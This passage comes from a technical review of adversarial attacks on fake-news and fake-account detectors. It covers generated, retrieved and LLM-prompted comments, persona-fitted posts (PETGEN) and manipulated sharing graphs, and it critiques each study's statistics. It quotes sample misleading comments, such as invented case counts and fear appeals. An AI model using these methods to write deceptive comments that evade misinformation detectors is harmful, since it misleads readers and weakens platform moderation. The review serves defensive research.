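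MALCOM beat HotFlip's one-word edits by an average of only 7 points against the unseen detectors, and the two were almost level against CSI on PHEME, at 0.888 and 0.879.

The white-box demotion rates, about 92% on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME, have no baseline, but the promotion baselines allow a rough estimate. If those baselines cover both real and fake articles, the surrogate classified about 58% of GossipCop articles and 47% of PHEME articles as fake without an attack. The demotion attack would then have changed about 81% of the remaining classifications from real to fake on GossipCop and 91% on PHEME. On GossipCop, demotion is clearly weaker than promotion, which reached 97% by the same measure.

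### The price of fitting in

Le and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. In this test, an attack succeeds when it misleads the surrogate.

| Version | Coherence, GossipCop / PHEME | Writing quality, GossipCop / PHEME | Success, GossipCop / PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 0.727 / 0.845 | 0.645 / 0.759 | 0.392 / 0.519 |
| Style module only | 0.769 / not usable | 0.741 / not usable | 0.434 / not usable |
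| Attack module only | 0.659 / 0.732 | 0.740 / 0.517 | 0.986 / 1.000 |
| Both modules | 0.730 / 0.812 | 0.759 / 0.776 | 0.981 / 0.966 |

The PHEME row for the style module alone lists a coherence of 1.431, but coherence is measured as a cosine, which can't exceed 1. The figure looks like one of the paper's diversity scores, so the columns have probably shifted.

On GossipCop, success without the attack module is close to the baseline, while removing the style module leaves success at 0.986 but lowers coherence from 0.730 to 0.659. The style module therefore improves fit with almost no loss of attack success on this dataset, and average success against the five unseen detectors is 92% with or without it. On PHEME, the style module lowers average success against unseen detectors from 93% to 86%, and success against dEFEND from 0.865 to 0.760.

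In the first row, a generator with neither module already scores 0.727 on GossipCop, almost the same as the full system. Attack training lowers coherence, and the style module recovers all of the loss on GossipCop and about 70% of it on PHEME. So most of the relevance seems to come from pre-training on real pairs of articles and comments, perhaps helped by candidate selection if Le and colleagues applied it to every version. The ablation removes the discriminator and the MMD term together, so it doesn't show whether MMD helps by itself.

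The quality scores, which use BLEU, are harder to interpret. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a comment also occur in a separate set of human comments. On GossipCop, MALCOM scores 0.759, higher than the 0.650 for human-written comments. Le and colleagues attribute this to people's more varied vocabulary, which makes exact matches rarer. A generator can therefore outscore people by using stock phrases. Removing the style module lowers the score to 0.517 on PHEME, a large enough fall to suggest that the writing got worse, but lowers it by only 0.019 on GossipCop.

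### Conditions behind the success rates

The tests above used articles without comments, but during training the program added each generated comment to the article's existing thread. When threads had more comments, the attack's success depended on how many adversarial comments the attacker added.

The attacker and defender trained on the same data, so the generator could exploit accidental patterns in it, such as phrases that happened to be common in comments under real news. The other classifiers could have learned the same patterns. The attack could be much less effective if the attacker and defender used different training data. Le and colleagues left that for future work, along with whether a generator trained on political news would work on health news.

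Finally, the targets were small networks. The code page's example surrogate represents each word with just 64 numbers. Tong and colleagues later attacked a stronger detector built on BERT, using comments from prompted language models instead of a trained generator. The detector's F1 on Weibo16 fell from 0.955 to 0.792, which shows that an attacker no longer needs a classifier's gradients to write damaging comments. The team cites MALCOM but doesn't rerun it, so the experiment doesn't show how well MALCOM's comments would work against a newer detector.

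## Selecting real comments and prompting language models

CopyCat's results suggested that an attacker might not need a purpose-built generator like MALCOM's, and later studies don't use one. One study picks human comments by measuring their effect on a detector, another tells an existing language model which words to use, and a third asks language models for particular kinds of deception without telling them anything about the detector.

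### Measuring a comment's influence

Koren, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, kept CopyCat's idea of reusing comments from the dataset, partly because they consider generated comments easy to detect. They replaced the random choice with an influence score, which compares the detector's output for an article with one comment and with none:

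$$I(c)=P(\text{fake}\mid a,\{c\})-P(\text{fake}\mid a,\varnothing).$$

Here $a$ is the article under which the comment $c$ originally appeared. Suppose a detector gives a true celebrity story a 40% probability of being fake based on its text alone, and 25% when a comment is included. That comment has an influence of −0.15, so it might help a fake story pass as real.

For promotion, the attacker collects comments from real articles and keeps only those with negative influence. He can also set a threshold to keep only the comments with the strongest effect. For demotion, he does the reverse, starting with comments from fake articles.

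The attacker then needs a comment that suits the target article, and Koren and colleagues tried two kinds. Topic-specific comments are close in subject to the target. Generic comments are very unlike the article they came from, chosen on the idea that they aren't tied to any one story. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, an earlier project on attacking dEFEND, found both kinds by grouping articles and comments into topics and measuring the distances between them.

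Distance from the original article is an imperfect test of whether a comment is generic. "I knew it" has little in common with any article and would fit under most of them, but an advertisement or a remark about last night's football is just as distant and would look out of place nearly everywhere.

The definition of influence is also unclear, because Koren and colleagues define it as a difference but later refer to a "percent change". Falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and from 0.20 to 0.10 are equal as differences, but as percentages they are 11% and 50%. A threshold on percent change would therefore favour comments from articles that the detector already classified as real.

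A bigger limitation is that the score describes a comment alone under its old article, whereas the attacker will post it under a new one, where other comments may dilute its effect. The score should therefore be most useful when the target has no comments, and Koren and colleagues found that their attacks worked better on such targets. They attribute this to the detectors being less accurate without comments, and both explanations could be true.

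### How well the selected comments worked

Koren and colleagues attacked dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa on GossipCop and PolitiFact, adding a single comment each time. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed a correct classification to a wrong one, which makes their success rate easier to interpret than MALCOM's.

Their 2024 paper describes the results but doesn't give the rates. Topic-specific or generic comments matched or beat both CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly all cases, and topic-specific comments did particularly well at promotion. TextCNN, which was only 69% accurate to begin with, was the easiest to fool. dEFEND and RoBERTa were both more than 80% accurate, but dEFEND was harder to fool. Koren and colleagues suggest that a detector designed for fake news has an advantage over a general language model, but they tested only one of each, which is too few to establish this.

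Part of the improvement over CopyCat may come from more attempts. Koren and colleagues selected several candidate comments for each article to avoid depending on one random draw. If an attacker can try all of them on the target and needs only one to work, the success rate rises even if the comments are no better. For example, if each of five candidates independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Koren and colleagues don't explain how they scored the candidates or whether CopyCat had the same number of tries.

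With a surrogate classifier, an attacker can choose comments without trying them on the target. Koren and colleagues also chose comments using RoBERTa, TextCNN or a recurrent network as the surrogate, then tested them on the three detectors. The comments again matched or beat those from CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly all cases. This is better evidence that influence carries over from one classifier to another, although Koren and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the datasets, much as Le and colleagues did.

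The method takes little work, since the attacker only has to run a classifier over an existing collection of comments. But the attacker can only use what people have already written, and a collection of old gossip may contain nothing that suits a new story.

### Using SHAP to choose words

In *A New Attack Surface*, Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) have a language model write the comment instead. Spezzano also worked on the study of real comments. Ahmed and Spezzano criticise retrieval methods for ignoring which features of a text drive the verdict, and they use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to find those features.

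SHAP gives each word in a text a score for its contribution to a classifier's output. Let $N$ be the set of the text's $n$ words, and let $v(S)$ be the output, say the probability of "fake", when the classifier has only the words in $S$. The score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when word $i$ is added to the words in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those words come before $i$ in a random ordering. The score is therefore the average effect of adding the word, over all possible orders.

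For example, suppose a classifier gives an empty text a 0.30 probability of being fake. With only the word "exclusive" the probability is 0.40, with only "insider" it is 0.50, and with both it is 0.80. "Insider" raises the probability by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 0.30. "Exclusive" raises it by 0.10 or 0.30, so its score is 0.20. The two scores add up to 0.50, the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty one.

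Two of the simpler methods correspond to single terms of this sum. TextBugger ranks words by deleting each one from the complete text, which measures only the effect of adding that word last. In the example this gives 0.40 and 0.30, which add up to more than the total change. Koren and colleagues' influence score applies to whole comments instead of words, and measures only the effect of adding a comment first. SHAP's average is fairer but takes much more computation, because a text of twenty words has more than a million subsets. In practice, programs estimate the scores from a sample of subsets.

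Ahmed and Spezzano use SHAP scores to find the words that push a classifier towards "fake" or "real". They then prompt a language model to write a believable comment on the article using some of these words, and add the comment to the article. SHAP needs only the classifier's outputs, so the attacker can run it on a surrogate without calculating gradients or querying the target.

Like influence, a SHAP score comes from one text, but the attacker uses it in another. "Insider" might push the classifier towards labelling a gossip story "fake" because of the words around it, but have no such effect in a comment on a film's box-office takings.

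The paper's abstract calls the method competitive with MALCOM, CopyCat and retrieval, and also claims higher success rates, which is a stronger claim. It gives no figures. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, does give some, but they are second-hand and need checking against the paper itself. The summary's header even shows 0% for TextCNN where its table shows 100%, perhaps because of a display fault. The table gives these success rates:

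| Detector | Fake news passed as real | Real news flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 100% | 1.40% |
| dEFEND | 3.56% | 18.83% |
| RoBERTa | 3.47% | 20.59% |

If the figures are correct, the 100% overstates how well the attacker can steer the classifier. TextCNN apparently labelled almost every article "real" once it had a new comment, including the articles the attacker wanted labelled "fake". Perhaps almost any fluent comment from a language model has this effect, in which case SHAP contributed little. Testing comments written by the same model without the list of words would show whether this is so.

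dEFEND and RoBERTa show the opposite pattern. The attack got about one real article in five flagged as fake, but hardly ever got a fake one through. For dEFEND, 3.56% is a tiny fraction of MALCOM's promotion gain on GossipCop, which was 75% of the articles outside the baseline. Ahmed and Spezzano's claim to beat earlier attacks could still be right if MALCOM also did badly in their tests. That would mean that MALCOM's original results depended heavily on their set-up, in which every article started without comments.

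OwnYourAI also reports how closely the language models, two versions of Meta's LLaMA 3, followed the word lists. In attacks on GossipCop, the comments used between 30% and 41% of the words they were supposed to include, and between 6% and 16% of those they were supposed to avoid. The lists influenced the wording only loosely, because a language model can't fit every word that a classifier responds to into a natural comment.

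### Comments that supply false evidence

Tong and colleagues used no surrogate at all. They drew on cognitive psychology to define three types of malicious comment, and had three language models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen-32B) write examples of each. They prompted each model to identify an article's key points, then write a misleading comment of the chosen type in the tone of an ordinary user.

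They illustrate the types with a true report in which a local health bureau announces no new cases of a respiratory illness and advises people to keep wearing masks in crowds:

- Fact distortion invents or changes facts. The example claims that the hospital actually reported 47 new cases.
- Logical confusion draws a bad inference. If there are no cases, the commenter asks, why the masks? Either the treatment doesn't work or the data is fake.
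- Emotional manipulation relies on fear and loyalty. The commenter has a friend at the hospital who says that officials are hiding deaths, and urges readers to protect their families.

The generated comments can also support a falsehood. One responds to a misleading appeal for help that spread after the 2013 Lushan earthquake in China. It calls the appeal credible and points to its specific details.

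These comments offer what looks like evidence, unlike "he's a conservative from a few months ago", which made a classifier reject a true *Guardian* story. A claim of 47 unreported cases would be strong evidence if it were true, but neither the detector nor most readers can check it. A detector that makes good use of readers' knowledge may therefore be easier to mislead with invented facts.

Tong and colleagues had two graduate-level annotators assess 540 of the comments, 30 for each combination of dataset, true label and type. A comment passed if it was relevant, natural, and of the intended type. Overall, 90.6% passed, ranging from 89.4% for emotional manipulation to 92.1% for fact distortion. The annotators also judged whether each comment could plausibly mislead someone, but it didn't have to in order to pass, so the 90.6% doesn't measure deceptiveness. There is also no pass rate for real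 comments to compare it with, and some of those might have failed, since many are off topic.

In an earlier version of the paper, Tong and colleagues also used a language model to convert comments into vectors, then measured each comment's distance from the average of the real ones. The generated comments were only 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations farther away than real comments typically are, so they were not obvious outliers by this measure. However, the measure ignores direction, so generated comments could still differ from real ones in a consistent direction.

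### Success rates that look like error rates

The mean success rates across three datasets are 0.206 for fact distortion, 0.241 for logical confusion and 0.283 for emotional manipulation. The earlier version of the paper names the types differently and reports the lowest figure for "perception-level" attacks, which it describes as shallow changes of wording. That description doesn't fit a factual distortion such as an invented case count, so the 0.206 may not measure exactly what "fact distortion" suggests.

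These figures also reflect more than the attack's effect, because the rate is already 0.145 with no malicious comments, when it should be zero. The reported success rate is probably just the detector's error rate, which includes articles it would have misclassified anyway. In the earlier version, Tong and colleagues' own detector was 88.8%, 83.7% and 82.3% accurate on the three datasets before any attack, an average error rate of 15.1%, close to the 0.145. Under a mixed attack its average error rate was 30.3%, close to the 0.287 reported as the success rate with three malicious comments.

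If so, the attack's own effect is much smaller, and the types differ more in relative terms. Subtracting 0.145 from the published rates leaves 0.06 for fact distortion, 0.10 for logical confusion and 0.14 for emotional manipulation. Emotional manipulation is then more than twice as successful as fact distortion, compared with 37% more successful in the published rates.

The ranking is less certain than it looks from these ratios. The test sets contain 182 articles for Weibo16 and 296 for Weibo20, both in Chinese, and 55 for RumourEval-19, which is in English. If each dataset counts equally, sampling error alone gives each mean a 95% margin of roughly 5 percentage points either way, and neighbouring types are only about 4 points apart. Comparisons between types should be somewhat more precise, because all three use the same articles. The 8-point gap between fact distortion and emotional manipulation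 is probably real, but the rank of logical confusion is unclear.

### F1 before and after the attack

Tong and colleagues also report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for real and fake news. The table shows how it changed for three detectors besides dEFEND: GenFEND, which adds comments generated by language models to the thread; Tong and colleagues' own BERT-based model, before they trained it to resist attacks; and Qwen2.5-32B, which has no special training for the task.

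| Detector | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenFEND | 0.921 → 0.577 | 0.889 → 0.642 | 0.662 → 0.457 |
| BERT-based detector | 0.954 → 0.789 | 0.934 → 0.729 | 0.823 → 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, slightly random answers | 0.831 → 0.282 | 0.823 → 0.367 | 0.553 → 0.343 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, most probable answers | 0.805 → 0.495 | 0.797 → 0.485 | 0.523 → 0.352 |

Every detector got worse on every dataset, and most of the drops are too large to be sampling error. The RumourEval-19 results are the least reliable because only 16 of its test articles are fake, so misclassifying one more lowers recall on fake news by 6 points. The first two rows are averages over three runs, which vary by only 0.01 to 0.03, but repeating runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few articles.

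The attack also replaced most of the original comments instead of only adding malicious ones. According to the earlier version of the paper, each test thread had six comments. The first four were one original comment and one malicious comment of each type, and the program drew the other two at random from all four groups. On average, 4.5 of the six comments were malicious, an attack ratio of 3. The clean scores came from the original comments, so the detector lost most of its useful evidence as well as gaining misleading evidence. A real attacker can't delete other people's comments. He could reach the same ratio with a few posts under a new article that has only one or two comments, but under an article with a hundred comments he would need to post three hundred.

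Qwen's fall to an F1 of 0.282 is the most dramatic result and the least stable. Weibo16's test set has 112 real and 70 fake articles, so always answering "real" would score 0.381 and always answering "fake" would score 0.278. The attacked model was therefore no more useful than a fixed answer. But that score, a fall of 0.549, comes from a setting with slightly random word choice (a temperature of 0.2). When the model always used the most probable word, its F1 fell by only 0.310, to 0.495.

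Tong and colleagues tested four language models with and without the randomness and concluded that the results are stable, because the average F1 on Weibo16 differs by only 0.004. But that average combines clean scores, attacked scores and scores after robust training. Removing the randomness raises the average attacked score from 0.308 to 0.379 and lowers the average after robust training from 0.473 to 0.406. These changes nearly cancel out in the overall average, which hides how sensitive the attack results are.

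Qwen lost more on Weibo16 in both settings than dEFEND, whose F1 fell by 0.175. This doesn't show that language models are easier to mislead than small trained detectors, because the two models also differed in training. dEFEND had trained on labelled articles from the dataset and could learn which patterns in the articles and comments were reliable. Qwen had only its general knowledge and the text in its prompt, which was mostly malicious comments.

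GenFEND, which uses comments that the detector's owner generates, lost 0.344 on Weibo16, about twice as much as dEFEND. Generated comments can't protect a detector much if it still gives weight to the real thread.

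## Posts that must fit the account that writes them

The attacks described so far fit a comment to its article but ignore the posting history of the account that posts it. If an account with nine curt complaints about burger bars posts a gushing paragraph about a wine list, the paragraph may suit the restaurant but still look as if somebody else wrote it. A platform can compare a new post with the account's whole history, and some classifiers judge the account itself from its posts.

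*PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) attacks classifiers of this kind. The attacker has an account that the classifier labels malicious, such as a fake reviewer's, and wants to write one more post that changes the label to benign.

### Classifiers that judge an account

Let $P_u$ be the list of account $u$'s posts, and let the label $y_u$ be 1 for a malicious account and 0 for a benign one. The attacker needs a new post $\hat p_u$ such that the classifier $F$ gives the wrong label:

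$$F(P_u\oplus\hat p_u)=1-y_u.$$

As with comments, the attacker can only add text, but only an account's holder can add to its posts, whereas anyone can comment under an article. Making a benign account look malicious would therefore require posting from somebody else's account. He et al. train their generator both to make malicious accounts look benign and to make benign accounts look malicious. They report one combined success rate, so an unknown part of that success would be useless to most attackers.

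They chose two classifiers, the Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Network (HRNN) and TIES. HRNN turns each post into a vector, combines the sequence of vectors into a single vector for the user, and predicts the label from that. Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020) designed TIES at Facebook to process a sequence of interactions. Each entry in the sequence records who acted, on what, and how, for instance by liking a post or sending a friend request. TIES also uses vectors that summarise each account's place in Facebook's network of friendships and groups.

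Text is an optional input to TIES, and Noorshams and colleagues left it out when they tested the system on 2.5 million accounts. They used 44 kinds of action and the network vectors, so the wording of a post made no difference. TIES alone did worse than Facebook's existing classifier, which used over a thousand hand-designed features. Combining the two raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of accuracy on the fake accounts, by 0.011.

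He et al. had no network data, so they kept only the part of TIES that processes sequences and trained it on posts. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could fool Facebook's own system, where text would be at most one signal among many.

### Attention over past posts

PETGEN's generator builds on the same kind of memory network as MALCOM's, but it also receives a summary of the account's history. Each past post $p_t$ has a context $q_t$. On Yelp the context is a sample of other people's reviews of the same restaurant, and on Wikipedia it is the opening paragraph of the article that the user edited. The new post has a target context $b$. The program compares $b$ with each old context using topic proportions from LDA, the topic model that also underlies MALCOM's coherence score:

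$$a_t=\cos\big(\mathrm{LDA}(b),\mathrm{LDA}(q_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},\qquad s=\sum_t w_t\,g(p_t).$$

Here $g(p_t)$ is a vector for the old post and $s$ is the weighted summary. The generator adds a transformed version of $s$ to its input at every word, so posts on similar subjects influence the new one most.

Suppose an account has reviewed an Italian restaurant, a café and a sushi bar, and the attacker wants a review of another Italian restaurant. If the three similarities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.500, 0.275 and 0.225. The Italian review counts most, but the sushi review supplies more than a fifth of the summary.

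The weights can't become much more selective than this. The similarities lie between 0 and 1, so no post can get more than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of another. He and colleagues used histories of at most twenty posts. In a history of that length, one perfect match among nineteen unrelated posts would get 12.5% of the weight, compared with 5% if all posts counted equally.

In the published formulas, the target context also reaches the generator only through these weights. If a restaurant resembles nothing in the account's history, the weights are nearly equal, and the generator gets almost no information about the restaurant.

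### Four training tasks

The generator first learns to predict each user's last post from the earlier ones. He and colleagues then train it on four tasks in turn, which together minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{style}}+\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\mathcal L_{\text{context}}+\mathcal L_{\text{recent}}.$$

They adapted the style, attack and context losses from MALCOM and added the loss for recent posts. For $N$ users, with $F$ as the probability that an account is malicious, the attack loss is

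$$\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}=-\frac1N\sum_u\Big[(1-y_u)\log F(P_u\oplus\hat p_u)+y_u\log\big(1-F(P_u\oplus\hat p_u)\big)\Big].$$

For a malicious account, only the last term remains, and it has the same form as MALCOM's loss for promotion. The style task trains a discriminator to distinguish generated posts from the same user's old posts. The context task reduces the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the generated posts and their target contexts.

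The recent-post task uses MMD again, this time between the new posts and each user's latest $k$ posts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{recent}}=\Big\|\frac1{Nk}\sum_u\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\phi(p_u^{T-j})-\frac1N\sum_u\phi(\hat p_u)\Big\|,$$

where $\phi$ places a text at a point in the space that MMD uses and $T$ is the number of old posts. (The paper's version leaves out the division by $k$, probably by mistake.) The idea is that people tend to carry on with whatever they have been writing about lately.

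Like MALCOM's MMD term, this loss and the context loss compare only averages, so neither would change if two users swapped their generated posts. The style discriminator scores each text separately, with no information about which user it belongs to, so it learns mainly what real posts look like and much less how a particular person writes. The personal fit must therefore come mostly from the attention over old posts and from the first stage of training, which gives the generator each user's history together with that user's next post.

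### Results on Yelp and Wikipedia

The Yelp data covers 3,940 reviewers, roughly half of them fraudulent according to Yelp's algorithm. The Wikipedia data covers 794 editors, half of them vandals whom administrators had removed. The typical reviewer had 9 posts and the typical editor 15.

The table gives the classifier's F1 after one added post, followed by the share of correct labels that the post changed. CopyCat adds an existing post written in a similar context.

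| Attack | HRNN, Wikipedia | HRNN, Yelp | TIES, Wikipedia | TIES, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 0.636 | 0.617 | 0.686 |
| CopyCat, white-box | 0.550, 21.3% | 0.610, 8.0% | 0.513, 16.3% | 0.625, 11.5% |
| MALCOM, white-box | 0.479, 25.5% | 0.570, 18.0% | 0.560, 18.0% | 0.538, 21.8% |
| PETGEN, white-box | 0.474, 27.0% | 0.550, 21.2% | 0.478, 24.0% | 0.501, 35.8% |
| CopyCat, black-box | 0.530, 22.1% | 0.609, 9.0% | 0.615, 15.0% | 0.618, 12.0% |
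| MALCOM, black-box | 0.524, 20.0% | 0.573, 17.5% | 0.599, 19.9% | 0.573, 15.4% |
| PETGEN, black-box | 0.511, 24.0% | 0.530, 22.3% | 0.578, 33.0% | 0.554, 19.7% |

The classifiers performed poorly even before the attack. He et al. don't say which F1 they report. If it is the F1 for malicious accounts, calling every account malicious would score 0.667 on Wikipedia and 0.656 on Yelp, and only TIES on Yelp did better. If it is an average over both classes, tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

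PETGEN beat MALCOM on both measures in all eight comparisons. Its largest lead in the share of labels changed came when attacking TIES on Yelp, where it changed 35.8% of correct labels and MALCOM changed 21.8%. When attacking HRNN on Wikipedia, the two methods' white-box F1 scores differed by only 0.005.

Much of this lead depends on $k$, the number of recent posts. He et al. tried values from 1 to 5 and chose 3, apparently using the same test results that they report. Against TIES on Yelp with $k=2$, PETGEN changed 24.1% of correct labels and the F1 after the attack was 0.565, which is worse for the attacker than MALCOM's 0.538. Against HRNN on Wikipedia, PETGEN did better than MALCOM on F1 only at $k=3$. PETGEN was clearly ahead at every value of $k$ only against TIES on Wikipedia.

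In the table, PETGEN oddly changed more of TIES's correct labels on Wikipedia when the attacker had only a surrogate (33.0%) than when he had the classifier's parameters (24.0%). Yet F1 was lower under the white-box attack (0.478) than under the black-box one (0.578). An attack can change many correct labels without lowering F1 much if it also corrects many wrong ones, so a black-box post may change the classifier's labels without reliably making them wrong.

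The gap in PETGEN's F1 may have nothing to do with what the attacker knew, because CopyCat's F1 also differs by about 0.10 in this case. CopyCat doesn't use the classifier, so its results should be the same in both settings. Since they differ, the two tests can't have run under the same conditions. CopyCat's share of changed labels was nearly the same in both settings, though, so PETGEN's jump from 24.0% to 33.0% remains unexplained. For HRNN on Yelp, the black-box attack was slightly better on both measures, although He and colleagues state that F1 always fell less in black-box attacks.

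Their black-box setting is also easier than MALCOM's in one respect, because it assumes the attacker can see how the target classifies many accounts. The attacker needs those labels to train the surrogate, an HRNN, to imitate the target. MALCOM's attacker trains a surrogate without any output from the target.

### The cost of sounding like the account

He and colleagues also tested parts of PETGEN separately. These are the Yelp results, with two scores for how closely the new post's topics match the user's latest posts and the user's posts in similar contexts:

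| Version | F1 | Labels changed | Match with recent posts | Match with posts in similar contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic generator | 0.625 | 11.7% | 0.349 | 0.187 |
| With recent-post task | 0.592 | 17.7% | 0.430 | 0.215 |
| With attention over history | 0.554 | 19.2% | 0.331 | 0.451 |
| With attack task against TIES | 0.499 | 45.3% | 0.357 | 0.250 |
| Full PETGEN against TIES | 0.501 | 35.8% | 0.397 | 0.398 |

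The attack task on its own changed 45.3% of correct labels, nearly ten percentage points more than the full system. But F1 is practically the same in both cases, so making posts fit the account barely weakened the attack by that measure. The extra changes must have come with more corrections of wrong labels.

On Wikipedia, the basic generator changed 26.5% of correct labels without any attack training, and the full system aimed at HRNN changed 27.0%. This suggests the labels were not very stable to begin with. The classifiers had only 794 editors to learn from, so almost any new text may have been enough to change a label.

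On Yelp, attention over an account's post history raised the match with its posts in similar contexts from 0.187 to 0.451, which supports the idea that attention accounts for most of the personalisation. The score is somewhat biased towards attention, because both use the same context similarities to determine which old posts count.

On Yelp, PETGEN was barely better than MALCOM at matching the restaurant, at 0.519 against 0.515 when the target was TIES. It was clearly better at matching the account's recent posts, at 0.397 against 0.321. Posts that suit a topic about equally well can therefore differ in how well they suit the account. Some of the second gain may not be personal, though, because all the Yelp reviews in the data are about restaurants, and a more typical review would match anyone's history better. Comparing each generated post with a stranger's history would show how much of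 the match is personal, but He and colleagues don't report such a test. They warn that a platform could catch MALCOM's posts as out of character, but they didn't test whether a detector would catch PETGEN's.

A fake reviewer also has to praise or attack the right restaurant. On Yelp, 70.8% of PETGEN's posts had the same positive or negative tone as the user's real review of the same place. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline. If 80% of both the generated posts and the real reviews were positive, randomly paired ones would match in tone 68% of the time.

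Two people then compared 50 pairs of posts, each with one from PETGEN and one from MALCOM, without knowing which was which. They rated the two posts equally realistic in 40% of their judgements and preferred PETGEN's in 58.33% of the rest, or 35 of 60. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, even if all the judgements were independent. The pairs contained no genuine posts, so the ratings don't show whether either system's posts could pass for a person's, which is a separate question from whether they fit a particular account.

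### Choosing which accounts engage

An attacker can also use an account's history without writing anything. In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors that judge a news post partly by who shared it. These detectors use graph neural networks, which represent users and news posts as points connected by shares. The network computes a vector for each news post by combining the post's features with those of the users who shared it. Each user's vector depends on what else that user has shared.

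Wang and colleagues' attacker can only add shares. In a direct attack, an account with a good record shares the fake story. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the fake story shares reputable news, which improves the account's record and therefore the story's. The indirect attack adds no activity to the fake story itself, so a platform that watches only that story would miss it.

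A reputable account has less effect when it shares a story that many users have already shared, much as an added comment has less effect in a long thread. Against the most vulnerable of three network designs, an indirect attack with ten reputable accounts succeeded on 30% of PolitiFact's fake stories with fewer than ten shares and 6% of those with at least a hundred.

The attacker controls three kinds of account. Bots have little history and can add one share each; "cyborgs", which people and programs run together, can add three; and paid crowd workers can add five. The crowd workers have the strongest influence because they have shared only real stories, more than twenty of them. A separate program, or agent, chooses the shares for each group. The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, and all receive a reward of 1 when the surrogate misclassifies the target story and −1 when it doesn't.

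On PolitiFact, the attacker had 170 accounts and up to 350 new shares. The indirect attack made the most vulnerable detector design misclassify 92% of fake stories, compared with 45% for shares chosen at random. For the other two designs, the rates were 33% and 28%, compared with 14% and 13% for random shares. These rates may include stories that the detector already got wrong, so the random results are a useful baseline. The attack was less reliable at demoting real stories. Against the most vulnerable design on PolitiFact, the trained agents got 31% of them misclassified, slightly fewer than random sharing did.

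He and colleagues treat an account's history as fixed and require the new post to fit it. Wang and colleagues' attacker can choose an account with a suitable history, or improve an account's history by sharing reputable news. An adversarial comment adds both a text and an account to a thread, so a detector that considers commenters as well as comments could respond to either. Le and colleagues removed the network features from CSI before attacking it, so their results don't show how much a commenter's reputation would help or hinder the attack.

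Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detector's design and could see the whole graph. In *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (2024), Zhu, Pan and colleagues objected that detectors build their graphs in different ways and that an attacker can't know which one a platform uses. They proposed an attack that uses fake social interactions and doesn't depend on a particular graph. Tong and colleagues cite another attack on detectors that use engagement, *Bots Shield Fake News* (2024), by Lanjun Wang and colleagues.

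In *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, Zeng, Peng and Li (2025) extend the method from single stories to communities. They first group closely connected users and stories. Their agents can then share the target, real news from the same group, or other fake news from the group. In tests on PolitiFact and GossipCop, their success rate averaged about 7 percentage points above that of the best earlier method, a relative increase of 16.71%. The agents learn from the detector's verdicts on the target and related fake stories, so an attacker without a surrogate detector would have to make many public attempts.

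Attacks on account classifiers now also manipulate data other than text. The 2025 survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* describes one attack that alters an account's follower, friend and post counts, and another that connects a single specially designed fake account to the account the attacker wants to protect.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, group comments, shares and bot behaviour together as attacks on social context. They see research moving from single changes towards long campaigns, in which groups of bots coordinate their posts and comments over many rounds. They also list simulating personas as a way attackers can misuse language models. Attackers today probably don't need to train a generator like PETGEN's to imitate an account, but a new account still has little history to imitate.

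## How the arrival of new comments changes the attack

The experiments described so far treat a thread or post history as complete when the attacker adds to it, but on a real platform people keep commenting. The attacker can fit a comment only to what is already in the thread, and usually doesn't know what will follow or when the classifier will next run. A comment that changes the classifier's verdict at first may lose its effect as new comments arrive.

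### Dilution and reversal

In a hypothetical example, a detector scores every comment and mislabels the article only if the average score falls below zero. Ten genuine comments score +1 each, and each adversarial comment scores −2. Five adversarial comments bring the average to exactly zero, so the attacker needs six to change the label.

| Moment | Genuine comments | Adversarial comments | Average of all comments | Average of the first ten |
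|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| After the attack | 10 | 6 | −0.13 | +1.00 |
| After ten more genuine comments | 20 | 6 | +0.31 | +1.00 |

To mislead the classifier in a thread with $n$ genuine comments, the attacker needs more than $n/2$ of his own, so six are enough against ten. If ten more genuine comments arrive, the classifier returns to its original verdict, and three would have been enough to cause this. The attacker needs eleven comments to keep the classifier misled against all twenty. He can post the other five later, which requires watching the thread, or post all eleven at once, which would outnumber the ten genuine comments already there.

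The last column shows a detector that uses only the first ten comments. Genuine comments already fill all ten places, so the six adversarial ones have no effect, and neither would any larger number. But four are enough if the attacker arrives early, because six genuine and four adversarial comments add up to −2. The attacker must post all four before the seventh genuine comment appears. Once the ten places are full, no later comment can undo the result.

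The order of comments does not affect an average, but it can greatly affect a recurrent network's output, because a new comment can overwrite much of the network's internal state. One adversarial comment at the end of a thread might then outweigh several earlier ones, and a genuine comment posted after it might cancel its effect just as quickly. The network can also learn to retain information for a long time, so there is no general rule like $n/2$.

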